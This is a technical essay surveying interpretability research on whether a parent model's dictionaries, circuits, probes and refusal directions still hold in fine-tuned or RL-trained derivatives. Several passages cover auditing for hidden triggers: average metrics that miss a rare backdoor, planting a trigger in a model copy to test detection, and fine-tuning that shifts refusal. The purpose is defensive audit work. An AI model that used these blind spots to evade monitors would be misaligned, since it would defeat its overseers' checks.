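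An engineer who trained a new dictionary on her fine-tuned assistant and compared its most important features with those of the parent's dictionary would find that most had changed, even if fine-tuning had not changed the model. Delisle and Tan traced the problem to the dominant direction, which a dictionary can represent with many combinations of features. When they removed that direction before training and added it back afterwards, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. A lab that publishes dictionaries for a popular parent model could do the same to make them more useful to people who build on it.

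Repairing the parent's dictionary may slightly adjust its features to fit the derivative without ever adding a separate feature for something the parent did not have. Some research has found features that seem to exist only in chat models. A repaired dictionary might spread such a feature across several old ones, where it would be hard to notice.

### What average scores leave out

Transfer scores are averaged over millions of tokens, so they barely reflect rare events. If a hidden trigger appears once in every 100,000 tokens and the dictionary entirely misses the resulting activation, the unexplained variance rises by about 0.001 percentage points, assuming the activation is of ordinary size. Nobody would notice this next to a loss of 7 to 8 points, though the trigger may be what an auditor is looking for. While a good transfer score is evidence that the dictionary still captures most of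 what the derivative represents, it provides almost no evidence that any particular dangerous feature is included.

The comparison with purpose-built dictionaries also somewhat favors transfer. Because of limited computing power, Galichin and colleagues trained their chat dictionaries on only 0.5 billion tokens, compared with 2 billion for the base dictionaries. The chat dictionaries still did better by about 9 points, and the gap would probably have been larger with equal training.

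Their deepest measurement was three-quarters of the way through the network, and dictionaries may transfer less well in the last layers. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested dictionaries from the base and instruction-tuned versions of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words in any order rather than strictly from left to right. On the instruction-tuned model, dictionaries from the two versions had nearly identical effects at every layer tested except the deepest, where the choice of dictionary clearly affected how well the model predicted text. This is one model of an unusual type, but the last layers are closest to the choice of words, which instruction training changes more than anything else. An engineer who wants to reuse a dictionary should probably prefer one from the middle of the network.

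### Reinforcement learning and reasoning models

Most of these tests used ordinary chat models. Developers now train many models further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program rewards correct answers. This training can be long, and the model may learn ways of working through problems that were rare in its pretraining text. It seems more likely than most kinds of adaptation to make a base model's dictionary obsolete.

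Two studies from 2026 suggest that a dictionary learned on the base model still works after short reinforcement learning. *SAEPO* (2026) presents a training method that uses a dictionary's features to decide which steps in a solution deserve credit for a right answer. The dictionary was learned from Qwen3-1.7B-Base's activations on web text and stayed fixed while the model was trained. The researchers then ran the models from before and after training on the same solutions. The cosine similarity between activations and the dictionary's reconstructions of them fell from 0.957 to between 0.932 and 0.940 on mathematics, and from 0.952 to between 0.945 and 0.949 on code. Of the 1,000 features that were active most often before training, 94.3% to 97.1% were still in the top 1,000 afterwards.

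The fall in cosine similarity from 0.957 to 0.932 is larger than it looks. At 0.957, a reconstruction misses at least 8.4% of an activation's squared length ($1 - 0.957^2$), and at 0.932 it misses at least 13.1%, so the minimum error on a typical token rose by more than half. The overlap of 94% or more is also a much looser standard than the intersection ratio, because it measures whether a feature is still common overall, not whether it is active on the same tokens. A feature could respond to entirely different words after training and still count as unchanged.

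The dictionary also had some advantages in this test. The training method relied on the dictionary's features, so it might have kept the model closer to them than ordinary reinforcement learning would. The 1.7-billion-parameter model also had the dictionary that worked best before any reinforcement learning. At that stage, the same researchers' dictionaries reached a cosine similarity of only 0.799 for Qwen3-4B and 0.847 for OLMo-3-7B.

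Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 13 checkpoints of training on mathematics. They trained one dictionary for each layer on activations pooled from all the checkpoints, so they couldn't test whether a dictionary trained only on the starting model would have been enough. Only about ten features changed substantially. The largest change in a feature's average strength was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, near the model's output, which fits the pattern in *DLM-Scope*. The features that grew stronger mostly marked arithmetic symbols, formula boundaries and breaks between steps. Those that grew weaker included features for the people, objects and units in the problem.

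Du and colleagues also found a sign that longer training changes a model more. After another 2,000 steps, the model's accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% even when they ignored the formatting of its answers, so it had become somewhat better at the mathematics itself. Both studies took their before-and-after measurements on models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. No comparable test on a large, heavily trained reasoning model such as DeepSeek's R1 seems to exist yet. The coding and mathematics versions of Qwen2.5 would be another hard case, since Wang found that their weights had moved much further from the base model than is usual in instruction training.

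### A test that would decide

A more decisive test would use a reasoning model whose developer has also published the base model. Researchers would run the base model's dictionary on the reasoning model's output at several layers, including the last ones, with the dominant direction removed. They would compare it with two dictionaries trained from scratch on the reasoning model, each using as many tokens as the base dictionary and differing only in their random start. The gap between those two would show how much variation to expect by chance.

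Researchers would also need to test the labels by checking whether descriptions written from the base model predict which texts activate each feature in the reasoning model. Finally, they could train a hidden trigger into a copy of the reasoning model, so that they know what to look for, and check whether any feature in the base dictionary responds to it.

Relying on the parent would look sound if its dictionary's reconstruction came within that chance gap, its labels still predicted what activates each feature, and the planted trigger showed up. If the reconstruction held but the labels failed for a few hundred features, reviewing the changes would be better, because the engineer could relabel those features and keep the rest. Starting afresh would be most justified if a repaired dictionary missed the trigger but one trained from scratch on the derivative found it.

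## Whether fine-tuning builds new mechanisms or redirects old ones

A feature from the parent model's dictionary may still be readable in a fine-tuned derivative, even if the published account of how the parent uses that feature no longer applies to the derivative. That account also depends on the connections between features, which fine-tuning can change.

Suppose that after fine-tuning, the phone company's assistant apologises and offers a refund when a customer complains. Fine-tuning may have built a new mechanism for this. Or the parent model could already write apologies and offers, and fine-tuning only changed when it does so. In the second case, research on the parent explains most of the behaviour, and the engineer only has to find out what triggers it.

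### The early case for redirection

Three studies from 2023 and 2024 supported the view that fine-tuning redirects existing mechanisms. They are now dated because their models were tiny, artificial or several generations old, but later researchers adopted their ideas and many of their methods.

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small networks whose abilities they had chosen. In the main example, they trained a network to count how often the letter *a* appears in a string, then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, *b* always appeared exactly once more than *a*, so the network could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one. After this fine-tuning, the network seemed to have lost the ability to count *a*, but deleting between 5 and 15 neurons brought that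 ability back and made the network worse at counting *b*.

Fine-tuning can add a small part, called a wrapper, to an old ability. If $f$ is the old ability, the fine-tuned network computes $g(f(x))$, where the wrapper $g$ is a step such as "add one". In experiments, this description fit best when fine-tuning adjusted the weights only slightly, as is common in practice. Larger adjustments could change the old computation itself.

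They also tested language models that had learned in pretraining to write children's stories with a twist and were then fine-tuned to avoid twists. After one version of this fine-tuning, 12% of stories still had a twist. Thirty steps of retraining on stories with twists raised that to 56%, while a control model pretrained without twists rose from 12% to only 31%. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests very small samples. But prediction error, which doesn't depend on counting stories, also fell much faster in the fine-tuned models than in the controls. Jain and colleagues warn that a developer could accidentally remove a safety wrapper by fine-tuning a model on something unrelated.

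In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied one ability in several derivatives of the original Llama-7B. The model reads a list such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", covering seven boxes, and must complete "Box F contains the". The researchers traced this ability to 72 attention heads in four groups. The first group gathers information about the part of the text where the box first appears. The second finds the position of the correct object, the third passes that position to the end of the text, and the fourth uses it to retrieve the object.

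They then ran the same 72 heads, with all the other heads disabled, in three fine-tuned versions of the model.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy with the parent's 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Nothing (the parent) | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with an adapter | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without an adapter | 82% | 72% |

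Random sets of heads of the same size scored about zero. The circuits that Prakash and colleagues found directly in the two arithmetic models had 175 heads, roughly the original 72 plus others, and each group of heads did the same job as before. When they copied the outputs of the fetching heads from an arithmetic model into the parent, the parent performed as well as the arithmetic model. They conclude that fine-tuning strengthens an existing mechanism.

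The parent's circuit accounts for at least 88% of each derivative's accuracy, but it explains less of the improvement from fine-tuning. Goat is 16 points more accurate than its parent, and the parent's 72-head circuit accounts for only 7 of those points. An engineer who relied on the published circuit would understand the general mechanism but miss the source of over half the improvement. Prakash and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied only one task.

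In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to make GPT2-medium less toxic. DPO trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred text in each pair more likely than the other. Before training, the model had neurons that made insults and swear words more likely when active. Training on 24,576 pairs reduced its average toxicity score on a set of provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208 but hardly changed those neurons. Small changes spread over many earlier layers had shifted the activations so that they no longer triggered the neurons. When Lee and colleagues made seven of the neurons easier to trigger, the toxicity score rose to 0.458.

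Fine-tuning changed a few neurons in Jain's networks, but in Lee's it made small changes across the whole model. An auditor searching for a compact wrapper would have found only the first. Lee and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from a term in DPO that penalises the model for drifting from its starting point. If so, their result may not extend to the training behind many reasoning models. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) notes that GRPO, a popular form of reinforcement learning, has no such explicit penalty and relies on low learning rates to limit drift.

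### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base model

Reasoning models write out long solutions before they answer, and they often stop to reconsider a step, typically with a word such as "Wait". Base models rarely do this, so it is a good candidate for a behavior that relies on a new mechanism built by fine-tuning.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied this backtracking in a Llama-3.1-8B model distilled from DeepSeek's R1. They ran the original base model over the distilled model's solutions and recorded its activations. They then computed a direction by taking the average activation about ten tokens before each point of backtracking and subtracting the average elsewhere. Adding this direction to the distilled model's activations reliably made it backtrack more, and worked about as well as adding a direction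 computed from the distilled model's own activations. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

Ward and colleagues found that neither direction made the base model backtrack at any strength they tried. So the base model already had the representation, and training added a response to it. The direction is only part of the cause, because it was present in much of the text whether or not backtracking followed, and the fine-tuned model sometimes backtracked without it. The study tested only one pair of models, and Ward and colleagues call the result an existence proof.

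Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to reproduce the whole difference between a base model and a reasoning model. They first trained a very small sparse autoencoder on the reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence. It sorted the sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking an intermediate result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they trained a steering vector that pushes the base model towards taking that step.

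The rebuilt system, which they call a hybrid, runs both models side by side. When the two models agree on the next token, the hybrid writes it. When they disagree, the reasoning model's activations determine which kind of step is due, the system adds the matching vector to the base model's activations, and the base model writes the token. The base model thus supplies the steps, and the reasoning model supplies the timing. The score is the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid closes:

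$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning model} - \text{base}}$$

Three of their nine reasoning models are derived from the same model, Qwen2.5-32B. These three had the following results on a test of 500 competition math problems.

| Derivative | Training | Base model | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% |
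| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitating worked solutions, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14.3% |

In Venhoff and colleagues' figures for three mathematics tests, the hybrids recovered on average about 76% of the gap for the four models trained by reinforcement learning alone, about 20% for QwQ, and about 8.5% for the four distilled models. The paper reports 11% for the distilled models, which matches the average over two of the tests. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps its base model can already take, while distillation teaches new steps or reshapes the old ones.

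The contrast is large and also holds between models of the same size. For the models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrid steered only about 5–12% of tokens, too few to determine the answers, and performance collapsed when the researchers replaced the vectors with random ones. But the reasoning model also influences how strongly the hybrid steers, and the vectors were trained on its choice of tokens. Venhoff and colleagues concede that a failure to close the gap could also mean that the method for finding vectors works badly on distilled models.

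Recovery also declined with model size, which the 76% average hides. On the two harder tests, it was 83–107% for the models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters but 49–60% for those of 7 and 32 billion. (A recovery above 100% means the hybrid beat the reasoning model, which happened where the gap was under ten points.) About half of what reinforcement learning added to the larger models on those tests is still unexplained, and these models are closer to the ones people deploy.

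The nine pairs include Ward's distilled Llama. Its hybrid recovered about 1% on one test and a negative percentage on the other two. The base model had a direction that could trigger backtracking in the distilled model, but steering the base model towards backtracking and the other kinds of reasoning step did not make it reason like the distilled model.

### Longer reinforcement learning

Redirection becomes harder to defend as training gets longer, because the model has more time to build something. Researchers disagree about whether it does. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning often raises the chance of solving a problem in a few attempts without enlarging the set of problems a model can solve in many. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at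 least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A base model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, a measure called pass@256. Reinforcement learning could raise the success rate per attempt to 60%, which would make the model much more useful but hardly change pass@256. The same source cites ProRL, a 2025 study of prolonged reinforcement learning, as evidence on the other side, because it reports behaviours that did not appear in the base model even after extensive sampling. Sampling can't fully settle the question, since a behaviour that never appears in thousands of attempts may be absent or just very rare.

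Studies that look inside the models mostly support redirection, at least for short training. Du and colleagues followed a small Qwen model through reinforcement learning and identified the features that changed. When they used those features to steer the model from before that training, they recovered around 80% of the gain. In mathematics, *Select and Improve* (2026) found that the largest improvement came from choosing better among strategies the model had been exposed to in pretraining, and reported no new reasoning patterns. The result depended strongly on what the pretraining data contained. Auditors usually can't see that data, so they can't tell in advance whether a given model had suitable strategies to choose from.

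*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) trained models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to play Tic-Tac-Toe. Training neither added nor removed information about the game's concepts, but it changed which features dominated the middle of the network. The researchers measured activations only at the last token of the prompt, before the model began to reason. They acknowledge that this would miss any circuit that forms while the model writes out its reasoning, where long training seems most likely to build one.

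No one seems to have traced mechanisms through a long run of reinforcement learning on a large model. Researchers could use Venhoff's method to build hybrids at a series of checkpoints from one long run and see whether recovery stays level or falls. If it falls steadily, the later training is probably adding mechanisms that the base model lacked. They would have to train the vectors equally well at every checkpoint, or the decline could come from the method.

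### Old components with new connections

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, object to the choice of tasks in the early research. Prakash's parent model could already track objects fairly well, so fine-tuning had a working mechanism to strengthen, but people often fine-tune a model because it is bad at something. Wang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned models of 1.4 to 6.7 billion parameters on five kinds of arithmetic problem, including sequences and least common multiples, that the pretrained models mostly got wrong.

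At a series of checkpoints during fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the model's answers, and kept the top 5% at each checkpoint as the circuit. They then counted the connections that entered or left the circuit between one checkpoint and the next, divided by the number in the first circuit, and averaged over all the steps. If a circuit starts with 1,000 connections and 200 enter or leave at each step, the rate is 20%. The rate for connections was two to three times the rate for components, calculated the same way. Most of the changed connections were in the middle layers, and the early layers changed very little. They interpret this as fine-tuning forming a new circuit from mostly old components.

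Part of that ratio comes from the method. A component stays in the circuit as long as any one of its connections does, so a component with twenty connections could lose nineteen and count as unchanged. Small changes in score can also move connections near the 5% cut-off in or out of the circuit. But Wang and colleagues have separate evidence that the connections matter. When they gave more adapter capacity to the layers whose connections changed most, accuracy was on average 2.46% better than with an ordinary adapter of similar size.

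Their result agrees with Ward's finding that the direction already existed but the response to it was new. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites related 2026 findings, including one in which reinforcement learning made activations stronger and spread them over more of a model's connections. The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because if fine-tuning reconnects existing parts, a researcher who lists the parts will see continuity, while one who traces the path from input to output will see a new mechanism.

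### Truthfulness and refusal

Du, Li and colleagues (2025, *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*) compared base models with their chat versions on several kinds of behaviour, mainly in the Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B families. To study factual knowledge, they paired true statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" with false ones such as "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied activations from the true statement into the model's processing of the false one, one layer and token at a time, and recorded which copies moved its answer towards "true". The maps of where Llama processes these facts were almost identical before and after chat training, with correlations of 0.98 or more on all seven sets of statements. They set the weaker half of each map to zero before comparing them, so the comparison leaves out places that contribute a little.

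Activations copied from the base model almost always worked in the chat model, but copies in the other direction often failed. Chat training had kept the old representations of facts and added new ones. An explanation of factual recall in the base model would therefore still be correct for the chat model, but incomplete.

The direction that separates true statements from false ones was very similar in the base and chat models, and a direction computed in one worked in the other. A monitor built on this direction for a parent model would probably work on a derivative with little more than a check. Earlier research had found neurons that regulate how certain a model is, and the base and chat models had largely the same ones. The difference in confidence between the models must therefore have another cause, and an explanation based on these neurons, carried over from the base model, would not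 account for it.

Refusal is the most useful test of whether fine-tuning builds new mechanisms, because it is a safety behaviour and one of the few with a simple explanation, the refusal direction. Connor Kissane and colleagues reported in 2024 that base models sometimes refuse harmful requests before any chat training, perhaps because their pretraining text includes people declining to help. Researchers can also compute a refusal direction from a base model, and the chat model's direction has an effect in the base model. This suggests that chat training strengthens a mechanism the base model already has.

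Du, Li and colleagues found that the refusal directions of base and chat models differed across four model families. The chat model's direction worked in the base model, but the base model's direction had only a limited effect in the chat model, which is the transfer an auditor needs.

Galichin and colleagues studied the features behind refusal in Gemma-2-2B. They listed the 64 features most selective for harmful requests in the base model and did the same for the chat model. Only five features were on both lists. The researchers then tried to rebuild the chat model's refusal direction from each list. The version built from the chat model's list controlled refusal in the chat model, and made it refuse about half of a set of harmless requests. The version built from the base model's list largely failed, getting the model to refuse fewer than 5% of harmless requests.

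They see this as redirection, because all the features came from a dictionary of the base model. But even the better reconstruction had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the real refusal direction, so about 74% of the direction's squared length ($1 - 0.51^2$) is missing from it. The rest may be spread over hundreds of weaker base features, or chat training may have created something the dictionary can't express. The base model also has no chat template, so they had to use a different prompt format for it, which could account for some of the mismatch between the lists.

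Under either reading, the practical result for an auditor is similar. An auditor who had studied refusal only in the base model would have watched 59 features that were not among the chat model's top 64. She would have known that a direction controls refusal but would have identified the wrong one.

### Which explanations an auditor can inherit

Explanations of what a component or direction represents seem to hold up best after fine-tuning. Representations of facts, truthfulness and an object's position in a list survived chat training or fine-tuning. Explanations of how a model carries out an existing ability are also fairly reliable, though fine-tuning may add components that aren't in the parent's circuit. If the parent was bad at the task, there may be no working circuit to inherit.

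Explanations of when a model does something are the least reliable after fine-tuning, and they matter most for safety. Base models already refuse, backtrack and check steps in some form, and later training changed what triggers each behaviour. Changing when a mechanism is triggered can do as much damage as adding a new one. Galichin and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmful content strengthened features already present in the base model and produced broad misbehaviour.

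The phone company's engineer is in a somewhat better position than the refusal results suggest, because her assistant is built on a chat model. The refusal studies compare a base model with a chat model, and developers train chat models partly to refuse. An adapter trained on support conversations isn't meant to change refusal, so the chat model's refusal direction may well still work in the assistant. None of these studies tested this further fine-tuning, and Jain's warning about unrelated fine-tuning applies to it directly. She would do best to start from published research on the chat model rather than the base model, and to check on the assistant itself which requests the direction responds to.

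## Measuring how far a derivative has moved from its parent

The phone company's engineer would save a lot of work if she could compute a single distance between her assistant and its parent model, and rely on published findings about the parent whenever that distance was small. But researchers measure the distance in a model's weights, activations or outputs, and which derivative has changed most sometimes depends on the measure.

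### Distance between weights

The most direct method subtracts the parent's weights $\theta_P$ from the derivative's weights $\theta_C$:

$$\tau = \theta_C - \theta_P, \qquad \text{relative distance} = \frac{\|\tau\|}{\|\theta_P\|}$$

Researchers call the list of differences $\tau$ a task vector. Its relative length is the figure that Wang reported for instruction training. Its direction is also useful, since two fine-tunes whose task vectors point the same way probably learned similar things. (The *Witness Overlap* test for lineage compares directions of this kind.)

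Weight distance doesn't depend on any test text, so an auditor can compute it without guessing what users will type. A distance of zero means the two networks are identical. Other values are hard to interpret because a network is more sensitive to some weights than to others. Rounding a model to 4 bits moves almost every weight, even though the publisher wants to preserve its behaviour. By contrast, Lee and colleagues more than halved GPT2-medium's toxicity score with small weight changes spread over many layers.

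### Similarity of activations

Activations are closer to what dictionaries and probes take as input. The usual comparison runs the same text through both models and computes the cosine similarity between the parent's activation $h_P$ and the derivative's activation $h_C$ at each token.

A score of 0.96 sounds like near-identity, but if both activations have length $\ell$, the length of the difference between them is

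$$\|h_C - h_P\| = \ell\sqrt{2 - 2\cos(h_P,h_C)} = \ell\sqrt{0.08} \approx 0.28\,\ell$$

At a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the parent's activation, the derivative's activation has moved by 28% of its length. At 0.99 the difference is still 14%, and at 0.999 it is about 4.5%.

A large component that fine-tuning doesn't change can also hide changes in the rest of the activation. Suppose 90% of each activation's squared length lies along one unchanged direction. An overall cosine of 0.96 then means that the remaining parts have a cosine of only 0.6, because $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.96$. The massive activations that Delisle and Tan studied can have this effect.

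Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the layout of many activations instead of comparing them one token at a time. A researcher puts the parent's activations for a set of tokens in the rows of a matrix $X$ and the derivative's in $Y$, subtracts the average of each column, and computes

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 when the two layouts are the same apart from a rotation and a change of scale. This is helpful for comparing Llama with Qwen, whose activations have unrelated axes, but it is a drawback for derivatives. If fine-tuning rotated every activation by 90 degrees, CKA would still be 1, but a probe that reads along a fixed direction would fail. Real fine-tuning is unlikely to do anything so drastic, but a high CKA score still isn't enough to show that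 the parent's tools work unmodified.

### Four fine-tunes of one chat model

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B IT, Google's small chat model, each on a different task. Like the phone company's assistant, they derive from a model that already had chat training. For each copy, he compared activations on held-out examples from its task before and after training. He also passed both sets of activations through the parent's published dictionary and compared the resulting feature strengths. These are the cosine similarities at layer 22 of 26 after training, using the largest dictionary, which has 262,000 features.

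| Fine-tuned on | Training examples | Activations | Feature strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Grade-school maths | 2,000 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 2,000 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 50 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The feature strengths changed more than the activations, which look almost unchanged. (The paper's introduction gives the lowest figure as 0.509 instead of 0.557.) The copy trained to refuse harmful requests changed least by activations, but by features it changed about as much as the maths copy and much more than the tool-calling copy. Some of this could come from the test text, which differed between tasks, and the tool-calling copy had only 13 test examples.

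Chopra takes the gap between the columns as a sign that stable activations hide a deeper change. As with the intersection ratio, the features may exaggerate the change, because a small shift in the activation can push a feature below its threshold. Moving the parent's activations the same distance in random directions would show how much of the fall comes from the dictionary.

Chopra subtracted the old activations from the new and looked for the directions that accounted for most of the difference. At layer 7, a single direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the variation, depending on the task. At layer 22, the largest direction accounted for only 17% to 33%. So the early change was nearly the same shift on every token, and an auditor could describe it with one direction, but the later change was more complicated.

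He then nudged the parent's activations along the most disruptive directions and recorded which features switched on or off. Some had nothing to do with the task. In the copy trained on sentence pairs, the study found one such direction at layer 22, and four of the ten features listed for it were for computer code.

The same counting weakens his conclusion that safety training mostly affects earlier layers. He bases it on 30 listed features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, but those totals reflect three disruptive directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The cosine similarities suggest the opposite conclusion. The refusal copy's feature strengths had a similarity of 0.898 at layer 7 and 0.707 at layer 22, which indicates a larger change at the later layer.

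### Divergence between outputs

An auditor who cares mainly about behaviour can compare the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next token $t$. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,C) = \sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{C(t)}$$

If the parent gives two candidate tokens 90% and 10%, and the derivative gives them 50% each, the KL divergence is about 0.37 nats. It is zero only if the probabilities are identical. The measure also works on a distilled student with a different design, if both models split text into the same tokens.

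Output divergence, like the dictionary's reconstruction error, is an average over the text the auditor chose, so a rare hidden trigger would barely affect it. Two models can also produce nearly the same outputs in different ways, as Clock and Pizza networks do, so a low divergence is weak evidence that an explanation of the parent also applies to the derivative.

### Whether the two models can be blended

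A different kind of test uses the path between the two sets of weights. The auditor blends the models in various proportions and measures each blend's prediction error $L$. The barrier is the largest amount by which a blend does worse than the two original models would lead her to expect:

$$B = \max_{0 \le s \le 1}\Big[L\big((1-s)\theta_P + s\,\theta_C\big) - (1-s)L(\theta_P) - s\,L(\theta_C)\Big]$$

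If there is no barrier, the models are linearly mode connected. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) asked in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* whether this reveals anything about the models' mechanisms. They call two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their performance unaffected. For example, a model that recognises animals by shape is not mechanistically similar to one that relies on the background, because swapping the background only harms the second model's performance.

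Researchers trained image classifiers on photographs, many of which had a small box whose position indicated the right answer, then fine-tuned them on images without boxes. In one case, 60% of the original training images had a box, and the researchers fine-tuned on 2,500 clean images with a low learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). The fine-tuned model got 75.8% of clean images right, but it still relied on the box when there was one. Its accuracy fell to 17.5% when the box was in a random place. When the researchers replaced the photograph and kept the box, the model gave the answer the box indicated 90.1% of the time.

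Lubana and colleagues also designed a fine-tuning method to create a barrier between the new model and the old one and train the new model to ignore the box. The resulting model scored 74.1% on clean images and 73.4% with a randomly placed box. The two fine-tuned models were less than two points apart on clean images, so an ordinary accuracy test would hardly have shown which one still relied on the box.

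In Lubana and colleagues' other experiments, fine-tuned models separated from their parent by a barrier also responded differently to changes in the input. The researchers conjecture that two models must use different mechanisms whenever no straight path without a barrier connects them, even after reordering neurons to match. They prove this only for a network with one hidden layer on simplified data. They also cite a 2022 study by Jeevesh Juneja and colleagues, which found that language classifiers not connected by a straight path without a barrier relied on different attributes of the text.

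The inference doesn't work in reverse, because two models can rely on different inputs and still have no barrier between them. Suppose two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, always equal the right answer in training. One model outputs $x_1$ and the other outputs $x_2$. Every blend of the two outputs $(1-s)x_1 + s x_2$, which is also right, so there is no barrier. If someone then scrambles $x_2$, the first model is unaffected and the second fails. Lubana and colleagues make the same point about linear models and accept that models with different mechanisms can be linearly connected.

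This limits what an auditor can conclude from Wang's blends of language models. Four of five base and chat pairs had no barrier on ordinary text, but that doesn't show that refusal works the same way in both versions, and other studies found that it does not. The large barriers between Qwen2.5 and its coding and mathematics versions are more informative. They suggest that an explanation of the base model may not hold for those versions. However, the conjecture concerns two models that both do well on the same data, and the evidence for it comes mainly from image classifiers.

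### Forecasting the change before training

All these measures need a finished derivative. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, try to predict the effects of fine-tuning from the parent alone. Their method relies on the observation that a model given worked examples in its prompt often behaves somewhat like one trained on such examples.

Let $f_j(x)$ be the strength of feature $j$ when the parent reads question $x$, and $f_j(E, x)$ its strength when worked examples $E$ come first. Using examples from the planned training data, the researchers find the 100 features whose strength changes most. Call this set $D$. Then they take questions $x$ and examples $E'$ from another subject and compute the SAE-based Transferability Score:

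$$\text{STS} = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_{j \in D} \big(f_j(E', x) - f_j(x)\big)^2$$

A high score means the other subject uses the features likely to shift in training, so accuracy on that subject should change more.

To check the first step, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 817 maths problems and found that 57 of the 100 predicted features were among the 100 that changed most. Two random lists of 100 from a dictionary of 16,000 features would share fewer than one feature on average. However, the 100 features that changed most accounted for only 25% of the total change.

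They then compared the score with the change in accuracy on a broad set of academic questions for three chat models fine-tuned on the same maths problems. In each model, the version of the score given above had a correlation of at least 0.75 with the size of the change. The correlations were similar when they fine-tuned the Qwen model on code (0.77) or health conversations (0.71). The correlations would probably be weaker across all subjects, because the researchers evaluated only those with the largest and smallest actual changes.

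The score predicts how much accuracy changes, but not whether it rises or falls. In practice, accuracy nearly always fell. The Qwen model lost 9.8 points in engineering and 0.2 in law. When Zhang and colleagues added 220 engineering and law examples to the training data, split in proportion to the scores, the new model performed more evenly on the two subjects.

The forecast worked poorly for reinforcement learning, which has no worked answers to put in the prompt. When the researchers used the features that had actually changed, the correlation was strong again, but finding those features requires training the model first.

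The first step may be more useful to an auditor than the score. Before training her assistant, the phone company's engineer could put support conversations in the parent's prompt, list the features that shift, and plan to recheck any published finding that depends on them. She would miss some, because the list in the Qwen test left out 43 of the 100 features that changed most. Zhang and colleagues also did not test whether a feature's label becomes inaccurate when the feature shifts.

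### When a distance predicts that a finding fails

For a simple probe, the relation between distance and failure is exact. A probe multiplies an activation by a fixed direction $w$ of length 1 and compares the result with a threshold. If fine-tuning changes the activation by $\Delta h$, the probe's score changes by $w \cdot \Delta h$, and

$$|w \cdot \Delta h| \le \|\Delta h\|$$

The probe's classification is therefore guaranteed to stay the same if its original score was further from the threshold than the activation moved. This guarantee is rarely useful at realistic distances, because the effect on the probe depends mostly on the direction of the change. In Gemma 3 1B, an activation has 1,152 dimensions. If it changed by 28% of its length and the change were spread evenly over all directions, the part along any one direction would typically be about 0.8% of its length ($0.28/\sqrt{1152}$).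 If the whole change were along the refusal direction, the part affecting a refusal probe would be 28%. The cosine similarity between the original and changed activations would be 0.96 in both cases.

So the engineer would do better to measure the change along the direction that a finding depends on, which takes no more computation than measuring the overall distance. For a dictionary, she can measure the reconstruction error directly. A safety finding is harder to check, because she doesn't know which direction an unknown hazard would use.

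The dictionary failed on the first Gemma 2B, whose weights had moved unusually far, and this supports using an overall distance. Gemma-2-2B is evidence against it, because most of its refusal features changed even though the base dictionary still worked. Chopra's study didn't test whether any probe or safety finding failed in his four copies.

A direct test would start with perhaps fifty derivatives of one parent, made with different data and training methods. For each derivative, researchers would record every distance measure, the dictionary's error, the accuracy of the parent's probes and the success rate of attacks on the model. They would choose a cut-off distance using half the derivatives and see whether it predicted failures in the other half. I expect the cut-off to work best for dictionaries, because their error is also an average over many activations, and worst for attacks.

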